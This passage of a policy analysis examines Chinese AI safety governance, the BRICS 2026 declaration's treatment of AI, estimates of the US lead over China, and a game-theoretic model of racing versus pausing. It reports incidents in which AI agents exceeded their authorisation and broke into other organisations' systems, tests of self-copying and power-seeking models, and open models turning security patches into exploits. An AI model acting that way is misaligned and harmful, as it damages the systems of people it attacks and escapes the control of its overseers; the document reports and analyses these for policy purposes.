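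No known Chinese rule requires a laboratory to stop training a model once tests show that it can, for example, copy itself to other machines. China has also not proposed putting independent monitors inside companies, which Amodei wants. Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, according to The Straits Times, but do not require them to. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft Framework 3.0, described a system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, an official at one of the regulator's technical centres admitted that China still lacks regular professional testing of safety guardrails.

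Hu Naying, a safety official at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, gives the frankest account of the gaps in *AI越界警示* (Hu, 2026), published by Xinhua on 28 October. Hu reports that the institute tried to reproduce the recent incidents. Under certain test conditions, some frontier models went beyond their authorisation and attacked real systems. Hu cautions that the incidents don't prove that AI in general is out of control or conscious, and that some of the tests ran without the safeguards that public products have. But Hu argues that AI's abilities have outrun the constraints on it, and wants to act while the problem is still small. Hu also points out that instructing a model not to go online is no substitute for cutting its connection.

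Hu writes that China needs to improve its methods for evaluating models during development, testing dangerous autonomous abilities and monitoring systems after release. The proposed remedies include incident reporting, independent testing of highly autonomous models before release, and better protection of model weights. Amodei asked for all three in some form, and the Global Times had called his demand to protect weights "containment".

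Several officials want legislation. China Daily (2025) reported that senior officials called for legal "red lines" at a November 2025 forum where Li Mingzheng, a vice-minister of justice, spoke. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen's essay asked for faster progress on laws covering AI research as well as its use, and for a supervision platform to give early warning of risks. But in August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting only that China was speeding up its research into a broader AI law.

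### What Chinese companies have promised

Chinese developers have published less about catastrophic risk than their American rivals. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, made the strongest written commitment. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, it joined American and European companies in promising to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a domestic set of safety commitments that Hu's institute helped to organise. They promised safety teams, adversarial testing and more openness, but did not commit to stopping development or deployment at any level of risk.

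By the end of 2025 the evaluator METR had counted twelve companies with published policies on severe risks from frontier models, and none was Chinese. The nearest Chinese equivalent is a framework published in July 2025 by the state-backed Shanghai laboratory where Wang Yingchun works and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy. It sets out warning lines and red lines for several dangers, including loss of control. It is a serious document, but it doesn't bind DeepSeek or Moonshot. Almost two years after the domestic commitments, Hu was still urging companies to carry out such promises so that they wouldn't "remain on paper".

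The American policies have limits too. OpenAI had a detailed one, but its agents still broke into another company's systems. Published thresholds don't prevent a model from getting out of control, but they are useful because they let outsiders see when a company has broken its commitments.

China's preference for open-weight models seems inconsistent with its warnings about AI that copies itself and gathers resources, since anyone can obtain the weights. Xi encouraged open source in the same July speech in which he asked for human control, and Chen's essay lists closed-source systems among the ways in which some countries monopolise AI. But open models also help defenders. Hugging Face analysed the July attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, because more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. For today's models, that benefit may be worth the risk, but this becomes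 harder to believe as models come closer to the one described in the framework.

### How sincere is the concern?

In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Sheehan and Singer see growing concern about loss of control in the 2025 framework. They treat it as evidence of what technical experts and policy advisers in China think. It can't show much more than that, because leaders may not listen to their advisers. The timing suggests that the concern is sincere, since the committee was already writing about power-seeking AI in September 2024, when there was no slowdown proposal to answer and little to gain by looking better than Trump. But the committee also published an English version, so it had foreign readers in mind too.

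Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, said in an article carried by Infobae that Beijing approaches AI safety through rivalry rather than as a shared humanitarian mission, and that it will never trade data sovereignty or political security for an international safety agreement. Gao was commenting on Chen's essay, and he is surely right about Chen. His view explains less well Wang Lihong's press conference or a state institute's work on getting models to misbehave. A government can fear an accident and also use that fear to look responsible abroad, as Xi did at a summit where the two countries agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

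Another view is that Chinese leaders don't think much about superintelligence. Writing in *China's AI Strategy* in September 2025, Di Dongsheng, a professor of international relations at Renmin University, compared the American pursuit of it to Daoist adepts seeking immortality, and said China was sensibly building specialised tools that earn money. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, introduced the English translation. She broadly agreed that the leadership favoured practical adoption, but thought Xi's faith in AI as a cure for the country's problems was messianic in its own way. The national "AI Plus" plan fits the practical approach. Its six areas range from scientific research and factories to elderly care and city management (Cowhig 2026).

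Di's account explains China's regulations better than the other two. Officials who think of AI as a product will write detailed rules about what it may do to the public, but few about what happens while a laboratory is training it. The account explains the frameworks, which mention a sudden leap in intelligence, less well. It may also be out of date, since Di wrote before Mythos and the July incident. A focus on applications also doesn't rule out ambition at the frontier. *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (Yao, 2025) describes the national objective as seizing rapid progress while guarding against "unchecked development". Few Chinese officials would admit that they might have to choose between the two.

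If a rule made a Chinese company hold back a finished model because it had failed a test for dangerous autonomy, that would be better evidence of China's sincerity than any speech, because it would put China at some disadvantage in the AI race. Hu's call for independent testing before release is a step towards such a rule, but so far it is one official's proposal in a state newspaper.

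## What BRICS leaders said about AI in New Delhi

At the BRICS summit in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September, Xi Jinping talked mainly about what AI can do for industry and offered to help other developing countries obtain it. The declaration that the leaders adopted on the first day has a similar emphasis. Xi called for human control of AI on other occasions, in Shanghai in July and at the White House on 24 September.

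BRICS leaders included AI in their plans for power grids, factories, banks and hospitals. They addressed its dangers only briefly and in general terms, and they seem not to have mentioned loss of control.

### AI in the 140 points

At least eight of the declaration's 140 points mention AI. The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI, goes through the text subject by subject.

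| Subject | What the leaders wrote about AI | Risk they named |
|---|---|---|
| AI itself | An "immense opportunity" for growth; wider access; trustworthy technology | "Potential risks", unspecified |
| Manufacturing | A BRICS centre helps manufacturers adopt digital technology and lets members exchange experience of AI | None |
| Energy | AI can improve grid management and the use of renewables | None from AI itself |
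| Finance | Members share experience of cybersecurity, AI and quantum computing | Risks from new technologies in general |
| Growth | A discussion paper covers AI and the green economy | None |
| Intellectual property | Patent offices should cooperate on AI, and rights holders deserve fair pay | Misappropriation and misrepresentation of knowledge and heritage |
| Education | Members should cooperate on safe and ethical use | None |
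| Health | AI can help countries prepare for health emergencies | None |

Eight is a minimum, because the leaders may have spread the main passage over several points and a news agency can overlook a passing mention. Eight points is about 6% of the total, a respectable share of a document that also covers the slave trade, sanctions, Cuba and the choice of the next UN secretary-general.

AI does not appear in the first 28 points of Xinhua's Chinese text. Those points include the whole chapter on reforming global governance, which covers the UN, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization. The absence of AI from this chapter is a little surprising, because BRICS leaders adopted a separate statement on the global governance of AI a year earlier. The closest reference in these points is in point 10, where the English version in *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026)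 lists "technological changes" as an international challenge alongside protectionism, migration and climate change.

Three of the eight passages name a risk. Only the main passage could cover an AI takeover, and only because the phrase "potential risks" is so broad. None of the eight, as ANI and the Press Trust of India report them, mentions extinction, loss of control or pacing. Reporters would probably have noticed such a mention, since the warnings from Anthropic were in the news all week.

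The leaders were more specific about digital security. Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026) lists the threats they named, including malicious software, cybercrime, disinformation and deepfakes. Nearly all of these count as misuse because a person is behind them. Aulakh (2026), in *Brics nations support open, safe and interoperable ICT ecosystem*, reports that the leaders also encouraged states to consider joining the UN Convention against Cybercrime. The convention, like the prosecutions Trump ordered in June, would do little about AI agents that break into systems on their own initiative.

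### Nuclear danger in the same document

The leaders wrote much more directly about nuclear weapons. In point 25 they expressed concern over the "growing risks of nuclear danger and conflict", according to Hindustan Times' *BRICS flags nuclear risks, steps up terror fight*. They called for reviving disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation. They also supported nuclear-weapon-free zones and urged every country invited to a UN conference on such a zone in the Middle East to take part in good faith. National Herald's *BRICS flags attacks on civilian, nuclear facilities; warns of nuclear risks* reports that they were seriously concerned about attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities and insisted that nuclear safety "must always be upheld, including in armed conflicts".

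In the nuclear passage, the leaders named a danger, judged that it was growing and pointed to the instruments for reducing it, but they did none of this for AI. The verbs, which diplomats choose carefully, also differ. To "express concern" about something is much stronger than to "note" that cooperation on it would be useful.

Some of the contrast comes from habit. Nuclear weapons have already destroyed two cities, and governments have negotiated about them for decades, so drafters can copy language from earlier agreements. For AI, they have no treaty to revive. A short, vague passage on AI is therefore weaker evidence of indifference than a similar passage on nuclear weapons would be.

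The nuclear passage shows that BRICS leaders could agree on a sentence about catastrophe despite their divisions. Russia, China and India have nuclear weapons, and Iran had recently come under American attack, but the leaders reached agreement by naming no country. They could have written a sentence about keeping AI under human control in the same way.

### The main AI passage, clause by clause

The main passage begins with opportunity. AI "presents immense opportunity to stimulate economic growth and sustainable development for all", the leaders wrote. Then comes one very long sentence on international cooperation, which Mint quotes in full. It lists six purposes:

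1. making AI resources more accessible "while ensuring its safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability";
2. making AI systems more energy-efficient;
3. fostering AI science and innovation;
4. developing trustworthy technologies;
5. using AI for "economic growth and social good";
6. "mitigating potential risks".

The leaders note that cooperation on all this would be essential to a "just, fair, equitable and prosperous future" for every country, especially those of the Global South.

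Safety appears in the first item as a condition on access, so it isn't quite an afterthought. But that condition concerns the products people receive. A translation service can be safe and reliable for its users in Addis Ababa while its maker's next model is escaping from a test environment in California. The sentence also presents reducing risk as a means to fairness and prosperity, without mentioning survival, and assigns no specific task to any company, regulator or government.

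Hardly any of this wording was new in September.

| Wording in September 2026 | Closest earlier wording |
|---|---|
| AI as an "immense opportunity" | Rio statement, 2025: a "milestone opportunity" |
| Access to AI resources | AI Impact declaration, February 2026: "democratizing AI resources" |
| Energy efficiency of AI systems | AI Impact declaration: the same phrase |
| AI science and innovation | AI Impact declaration: use of AI in science |
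| Trustworthy technologies | AI Impact declaration: trustworthiness of AI systems |
| "Economic growth and social good" | AI Impact declaration: the same phrase |
| "Mitigating potential risks" | Rio statement: governance "should mitigate potential risks" |
| "Especially those of Global South" | Rio statement: nearly the same phrase |

The AI Impact declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has seven "chakras", or pillars, and the BRICS sentence reuses five of them with little change. India chaired BRICS in 2026, so its officials probably started with the themes of their own February summit and added Rio's phrase about risk.

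BRICS leaders wrote in their Rio statement of July 2025 that the global governance of AI "should mitigate potential risks and address the needs of all countries". Risk came first there, before the needs of developing countries. In New Delhi, fourteen months later, it came last of six items. The new order may be an accident of editing, but it gave risk less prominence, even though AI agents had begun breaking into other people's servers since the Rio statement.

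The February declaration was hardly alarmist, but it also had a little more on security. In its paragraph on secure and trusted AI, the signatories call a better understanding of "potential security aspects" important and point developers to the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of testing tools and benchmarks. Mint's *India AI Impact Summit declaration endorsed by 88 nations, global organisations* (2026) reproduces the paragraph. The main BRICS sentence has no equivalent. It also omits the February text's approval of "industry-led voluntary measures", which had suited Washington, without replacing it.

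The leaders committed to implementing the Rio statement, but this does not necessarily make up for what they left out in New Delhi. The Rio statement says AI governance must operate under national regulatory frameworks and respect sovereignty, so a government can claim to be implementing it by continuing what it already does at home. The Rio summit's main declaration also called for a global effort to build a system of AI governance that reflects the shared values of BRICS, according to TASS's *Global AI governance must address needs of all nations*. This is more ambitious, but while Iran, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates all want more AI, it is hard to say what other values they share on it.

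News agencies gave foreign readers different impressions of the passage. Xinhua's English summary, carried in Global Times' *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026), mentions AI's "immense opportunities" but omits the risks. In the Russian agency Interfax's loose translation, the leaders assert that AI technologies carry risks for the development of all countries, which is stronger than anything in the passage's English text.

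### How BRICS writes a declaration

The leaders adopted their text on the day Amodei published his essay, but they were not answering him. India had convened more than 400 BRICS meetings in thirty cities during the year. Most were not drafting sessions, but they give an idea of how much officials settle before the leaders arrive. Brazil also held more than 200 preparatory meetings in 2025, according to D'Auria's *BRICS Summit signs historic commitment in Rio* on the Brazilian presidency's website.

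Much of the AI passage was ready by the spring. BRICS foreign ministers met in New Delhi on 14 and 15 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face and four months before Coxon resigned. According to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026), their document already described AI as a major opportunity for growth and sustainable development, and called for cooperation to make AI resources more accessible.

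The July incident was public seven weeks before the summit, so the drafters had time to react to it. Parts of the declaration were evidently not settled until late. The May meeting had ended without a joint declaration because members disagreed about the Middle East, so India issued a document in its own name, as Defence24's *BRICS summit reveals fault lines over Middle East* (2026) explains. In September the members reached consensus only after overcoming sharp differences between Iran and the United Arab Emirates over the war, according to Deccan Chronicle's *BRICS Leaders Voice Concern over 'Growing Risks' of Nuclear Conflict* (2026). Diplomats trying to get those two governments to agree had little reason to reopen an AI passage that had caused no trouble.

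Sources differ on how many governments had to consent. *Los BRICS comprometidos con un mundo multipolar* (2026), from the Cuban state news agency ACN, counts ten members. *BRICS Declaration 2026* gives the number as eleven but names only ten, and National Herald includes Saudi Arabia among the countries that joined in 2024. Saudi Arabia has taken part in meetings since BRICS invited it in 2023 but has not clearly confirmed that it joined, so ten is the safer count.

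The ten countries want different things from AI. China sells models and wants other countries to adopt them. Russia and Iran are under Western sanctions and would like technology that the United States can't cut off, while the United Arab Emirates has built its AI plans around American chips. All ten can support wider access to AI and a more prosperous Global South, but they would find it much harder to agree on who should slow down, who should inspect AI labs, or whether Chinese developers should admit foreign evaluators.

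### What the silence can show

The declaration does not mention loss of control, perhaps because nobody proposed it. A member may instead have proposed it and met an objection, or given it up in exchange for something on trade or the war. BRICS does not publish its negotiating drafts, so outsiders can't tell why it was left out.

The silence doesn't show that the members think the danger is imaginary. Five of the ten had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which covers loss of control. On the Monday after Saturday's meeting in New Delhi, China's standards committee published the new version of its guidance, which describes AI that copies itself and seeks power.

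The omission suggests that no government wanted such a sentence badly enough to get it into the text. This is modest evidence about their priorities, and it is stronger for China and India, which had the most influence over the text, than for Ethiopia, which had very little.

The omission may also last, because next year's drafters will start from this year's wording. China chairs BRICS in 2027 and will host the next summit. If Xi wants other governments to accept that AI must remain under human control, his officials can put the phrase in the first draft. China would not have to give up chips or market share, and a member that objected would have to explain why.

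### What Xi offered

Xi's speech was mostly a list of offers. Adevărul's *China preia inițiativa în domeniul inteligenței artificiale în BRICS*, a Romanian report that draws on the American broadcaster CNBC, describes them. China would lead the creation of an open-source AI community for BRICS, support cooperation on large language models, hold AI seminars and training courses, and help set up a cloud platform for a shared digital ecosystem. Xi also proposed an alliance for training engineers and an exchange programme for young innovators, offered help with smart factories, and invited the members to take part in the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. He urged them to "firmly seize the initiative", in the words of TASS's *BRICS nations must strengthen cooperation in AI technology*.

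Zhao Yang (2026) explains this thinking most clearly in an October article in the state-run magazine China Today. Zhao argues that AI produces large economic gains only when people use it in factories, fields, hospitals and supply chains. BRICS countries have plenty of all four, and by Zhao's figures they account for about half the world's population, 30% of its economic output and a fifth of its trade. On this view, the large gains from AI will come in BRICS countries, whoever trains the best model.

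Adevărul notes that Xi did not address the current debate about AI safety. According to the Azerbaijani site Zerkalo, however, he called for faster work on a global system for governing AI, based on broad international consensus, at the summit's wider session with guest countries. The call came in a passage about security threats, but it was still far from his language in July. Xi talked about human control at a technology conference and beside an American president, but about growth when he addressed developing countries, perhaps because he judged that they wanted to hear about it.

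These offers would help China as well as the recipients. Engineers who train on Chinese models will tend to keep using them, and a government that builds its services on a Chinese platform will be slow to leave it. The offers differ in how much independence they would leave the recipients. Once a country has downloaded an open-weight model, no foreign government can switch it off, but whoever runs a cloud platform's servers can cut off its users. If China runs this platform, the members will have exchanged dependence on Washington for dependence on Beijing, despite the "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem" that the declaration promises.

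### Ramaphosa's proposals

President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa came much closer to answering the warnings. He proposed independent scientific evaluation of AI, human control over it, mandatory incident reporting, and safeguards that get stricter as systems become more capable. He also asked for help in building AI capacity in developing countries.

Several of these proposals resemble Amodei's, though Ramaphosa had no company to protect or rival to hold back. Both want independent evaluators and incident reporting. Safeguards that rise with capability differ from pacing but could have a similar effect. If a developer may not pass a capability level until the matching safeguards exist, it has to wait whenever the safety work falls behind. How much this slows developers depends on who sets the levels and who checks them, and a list of principles does not settle either.

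The July incident supports compulsory reporting more than any other proposal. A legal duty to report might have made OpenAI disclose its part sooner. It wouldn't have helped in May, when the first signs appeared, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't recognised.

President Ramaphosa's speech carries more authority than a newspaper commentary or a ministry's guidance, but BRICS did not adopt it as its position. Of his five proposals, only the one on capacity for developing countries has a clear counterpart in the main AI passage. South Africa also has little leverage of its own because it has no frontier developer to regulate. It could at most control how people use foreign models on its territory.

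South Africa's weakness gives it one advantage. Beijing had objected to Amodei himself and to his chip controls, and Washington feared that slowing down would help China. Ramaphosa's list contains no chip controls, and nobody could plausibly accuse South Africa of trying to win the AI race, so either government would have had to respond to the proposals themselves.

BRICS could take up part of the list without creating a new institution. The declaration already encourages exchanges between members' computer emergency response teams, which deal with break-ins. In finance, the members have a Rapid Information Security Channel and hold annual cyber exercises. These specialists would probably be the first to deal with an attack by a runaway agent, because to the victim it would look like any other intrusion. BRICS could ask them to record whether an AI system had acted on its own. This small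 change would give governments without AI laboratories some evidence of their own about how often this happens.

### Should access come first?

One reason for BRICS governments to put access to AI first is that members other than China have no company near the frontier. They have no frontier research to slow down, but they can decide whether their hospitals, schools and power companies use AI. Another reason is poverty, which the leaders call the greatest global challenge in point 15 of the declaration. Poverty kills people every day, in numbers that nobody disputes, whereas estimates of extinction risk range from negligible to near certain. If AI can detect an outbreak sooner or keep a grid running, people will die in a country that goes without it for a few years. A government in Ethiopia could reasonably give those deaths more weight than Evan Hubinger's 10% estimate.

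These countries have also already experienced the danger of dependence. In June a decision in Washington cut off customers around the world from Anthropic's two best models, and American organisations were the first to regain access to one of them. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil had made the political argument at the 2025 Rio summit, where he declared that AI must not be "a privilege for the few" or a tool of manipulation "in the hands of millionaires", D'Auria reports in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*. From that point of view, it looks suspicious when the same few people announce that the technology has become too dangerous to spread.

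Safety is also an argument for access, because a country without computing power or trained researchers can't test a frontier model and has to take the word of Anthropic, OpenAI or the Chinese government on whether it is dangerous. Ramaphosa's independent evaluation would mean little to most of the world if every qualified evaluator worked in California, London or Beijing. Training and computing power would let other countries take part in oversight.

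Someone who thinks the summit missed the warning can accept nearly all of this. Human extinction would end economic development, and an AI takeover would not spare the countries that had contributed least to it. Smaller disasters would probably hit those countries harder than others. The botnet that Amodei fears would spread most easily among old, badly maintained computers, and poorer countries have many of those and few people to clean them up. The leaders of about half of humanity met seven weeks after AI agents had attacked a company on their own initiative. Among them was Xi, the only leader apart from Trump with frontier laboratories under his authority. They had an unusually good opportunity to tell both superpowers that they expected AI to stay under control, but on that subject they mentioned only "mitigating potential risks".

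The criticism is partly unfair about timing, since nobody could expect ten governments to absorb Amodei's essay in an afternoon. It is stronger on substance, because the arguments for access explain why these leaders would devote most of their AI passage to growth, but not why they left out even a sentence on human control. Adding one would not have weakened the call for access, as Ramaphosa showed by asking for both.

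Access and safety conflict over the release of the most capable models. An open-source community like the one Xi proposed is a good way to share a model that reads X-rays. But sooner or later one of its members will have a model that can break into other people's computers on its own, and will have to decide whether to publish the weights. Ramaphosa's rule would require the developer to have stronger safeguards first, and for some models that would mean not publishing the weights at all. The sentence that the leaders adopted would allow either decision.

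## The race argument: how large the US lead is and what follows from it

The size of the US lead in AI should matter to all sides, but estimates run from about two months to two years. Trump says America must not risk its lead. Amodei thinks a well-protected lead would let America slow down safely, but Beijing describes that protection as containment. Countries further behind have reason to fear that a pause would keep them behind.

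### How far behind is China?

Trump's estimate of the US lead grew during September. On September 10 he put it at a year. On September 26, after Xi's visit to Washington, he put it at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and added that some people say two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He gave no source for these figures. He may have seen classified evaluations, but American companies are unlikely to have extended their lead by six months in the 16 days between the two statements.

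Published measurements give a much smaller lead. Most researchers score the best Chinese or open-weight model on a set of tests, then look up when a leading American model first did as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best public model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier, so Raschka puts Kimi about three months behind.

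Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By this method the gap grows by one day every day until the next strong open-weight release, then drops, so the answer depends partly on the date of the check. The method also shows only when an American company passed Kimi's present level, not how long Moonshot will need to reach 368.

The gap looks wider in hacking. In October the research group Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models, according to its *Open-weight models* page. The underlying index combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits (working attacks on software flaws). Across all abilities, Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months between January and May.

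Government testers have also measured the gap. In April, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the same model and GLM-5.2 only on hacking and found both four to seven months behind, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* For most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

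Estimates of the gap depend heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, put open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The likely reason is that developers can train their models for tests they have seen. If so, most published figures understate the gap. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz suspected that test scores had overstated the ability of Moonshot's earlier model, and guessed in July that it was really about six months behind.

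Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, instead measured the gap by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It estimated the gap at 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It also calculated that open models were improving faster than closed ones, at a rate that would have eliminated the gap within a year. By November the trend seemed to have reversed. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis' main index. It also reported that the gap could grow to nine months as Washington restricts chips and American companies resist distillation. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime, which accounts for some of the difference.

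| Who | When (2026) | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | September | Unstated | 12 to 18 months; "some people say" 24 |
| CAISI | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro, many abilities | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Best open-weight models, many abilities | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Open-weight models, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
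| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, many abilities | About 3 months |

All these measurements leave out unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI published figures in November showing its next internal model ahead of anything it sells. America's true lead may therefore be longer than the public one, although Chinese companies could be holding models back too. Most of the measurements also cover only open-weight models, so a better Chinese model with closed weights wouldn't count.

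Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. Mozilla recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more specialised chips, so a country short of chips can run fewer copies. If power comes from running millions of agents, America is further ahead than the test scores suggest.

A month of lead is worth more than it used to be. Mowshowitz observed that the US lead had shrunk in months but that "the months are denser now", because each one brings more progress.

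Three to eight months is a fair summary of the US lead in public models. The Center for a New American Security, which wants tougher action against Chinese AI, gave a wider range of three to twelve months in a report that the Chinese site Huxiu carried in translation. Trump's figure of a year and a half could be right only if America's unreleased models are far ahead of China's.

### Reasons to race at any distance

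Trump told reporters that America would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading by a lot and meant to keep it that way. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that in July, when Kimi K3 seemed to show China catching up, his adviser David Sacks had argued that America could not risk slowing down through excessive regulation. If a large lead and a small lead are both reasons not to slow down, then measuring the lead cannot change the policy.

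People in Washington told Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, that America should get further ahead so that it could feel comfortable slowing down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking how far ahead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian concludes that the obstacle is more psychological than technical, and that people keep finding Chinese strengths to worry about that would hardly matter during a slowdown. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as America but lacks the advanced chips to use the extra power for AI. A few star researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

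Qian's argument is persuasive for a slowdown of a few months, but over several years China's spare electricity and growing chip industry could matter a good deal.

In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei writes that pacing among democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have", and that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than this. He wants an extra year or two for safety, but the measured lead is three to eight months, so by his own rule America can't get that much time alone. He proposes to widen the lead, but he expects this to take three to five years, and he fears a catastrophic swarm of agents within 6 to 12 months. Most of the extra time would therefore have to come from an agreement with China, which he puts last in his plan.

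Trump rejects the plan, but his estimate of the US lead supports it much better. With a lead of eighteen months, America could slow down by a year and still be ahead, which is one of the better arguments for the plan. Alberto, who writes about AI on the blog The Algorithmic Bridge, similarly argues that the West can pace AI development without losing its dominance because China is too far behind.

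Amodei's rule also assumes that the follower keeps its speed when the leader slows down, which is doubtful if the follower is partly copying. A Chinese company that trains on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation, has less to learn from them when they stop improving. It could catch up fairly easily but find it much harder to pull ahead. A three-month lead would therefore probably last somewhat longer than three months, though how much longer depends on how much of China's progress comes from distillation, which is in dispute.

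### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the argument works. Suppose a country values the future at 100 if it stays ahead in AI, at 60 if its rival overtakes it, and at 0 if there is a catastrophe. The expected value of a policy is the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by 100 if the country stays ahead, or by 60 if it is overtaken.

| Policy | Risk of catastrophe | Position afterwards | Expected value |
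|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10% | Ahead | 0.90 × 100 = 90 |
| Pause alone for six months with a twelve-month lead | 5% | Ahead | 0.95 × 100 = 95 |
| Pause alone for six months with a three-month lead | 8% | Behind | 0.92 × 60 = about 55 |
| Both countries pause | 5% | Still ahead | 0.95 × 100 = 95 |

The risk falls less in the third row because the rival continues, passes the country that paused and does the dangerous work itself.

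If the risk is zero, racing is worth the full 100 and no pause can beat it, whatever the lead, so anyone who believes the danger is a hoax is right to reject a pause. Accepting the 10% risk doesn't settle the matter, because the same six-month pause gains 5 points with a twelve-month lead and loses 35 with a three-month lead. An argument that considers only the risk, or only the lead over China, is therefore incomplete.

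People disagree most fiercely about the value of coming second. Treasury Secretary Bessent has said that nothing else would matter if China won, so for him it should be close to 0 instead of 60. The third row then drops to 0, and pausing alone from a short lead looks like a terrible choice. The other three rows do not change, because the country does not fall behind in any of them. Even Bessent should therefore prefer a joint pause to racing, if he accepts the 10% and trusts the agreement. Someone who barely minds which country wins, a view very few people in Washington hold, might put second place at 98. Pausing alone from a short lead is then worth just over 90, slightly better than racing.

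The calculation can also include the risk that China agrees to a joint pause, secretly continues, and leaves America in the position of the third row. The joint pause is still better than racing if the chance of successful cheating is below about one in eight, or about one in nineteen if second place is worth nothing. The people most afraid of a Chinese victory therefore need much better verification than others do, but they still have a reason to want verification.

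In his November essay, Amodei objects to treating AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices can change the odds. Part of this objection applies to the example, which assumes that the risk falls because six months pass. A pause in which nobody did any safety work would achieve nothing. A country that raced but spent far more on safeguards might also get its risk below 10% without slowing down. Amodei thinks that slowing down and stronger safeguards are both necessary. Huang, who would let each company decide its own pace, presumably expects ordinary engineering to be enough.

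### Thieves, domestic rivals and a careless follower

The example assumes a country keeps its lead until it chooses to use it. But a thief who copied the weights of the best American model could erase most of a twelve-month lead in a day, and a pause would leave that model on the company's servers. One theft could move America from the second row of the table to the third. Protecting weights, which the Global Times called containment, is therefore necessary for a safe pause.

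The example also treats each country as a single player. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Musk's company. An American company that paused alone would lose its place to other American companies long before China benefited. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba compete with one another in the same way. In the same article, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the gap between the two countries "narrow and fragile". The leads between companies in the same country are often even narrower, so a voluntary pause by one company is hard to sustain.

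The race argument's most serious omission is that the side that is behind could cause the catastrophe. Two models that were months behind the frontier could already do real damage. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out offensive hacking operations. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

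Adding this risk to the example as a separate 5% chance that the rival later causes a catastrophe lowers racing from 90 to about 86, and pausing alone with a long lead from 95 to about 90. A joint pause could stay near 95, but only if it made the rival more careful too. Being ahead of China doesn't protect America from a Chinese accident, although America could use the lead to prepare its defences. The follower's risk is therefore one of the stronger reasons to negotiate, and people who talk only about winning tend to leave it out.

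### What a formal model of the race shows

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the best-known mathematical model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much care to take. Taking more care slows a team down, the fastest team wins, and the winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the care it took. The model uses "enmity" to measure how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

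When the teams know one another's skill, the leader's best level of care is its lead divided by the enmity, up to complete safety, because the second team will cut corners to win if the leader takes more care than that. In the worked example, losing takes away 40 points out of 100, so the enmity is 0.4, and a lead of 0.2 on the model's scale allows a care level of 0.5. If losing is as bad as a catastrophe, the enmity is 1 and the same lead allows a care level of only 0.2.

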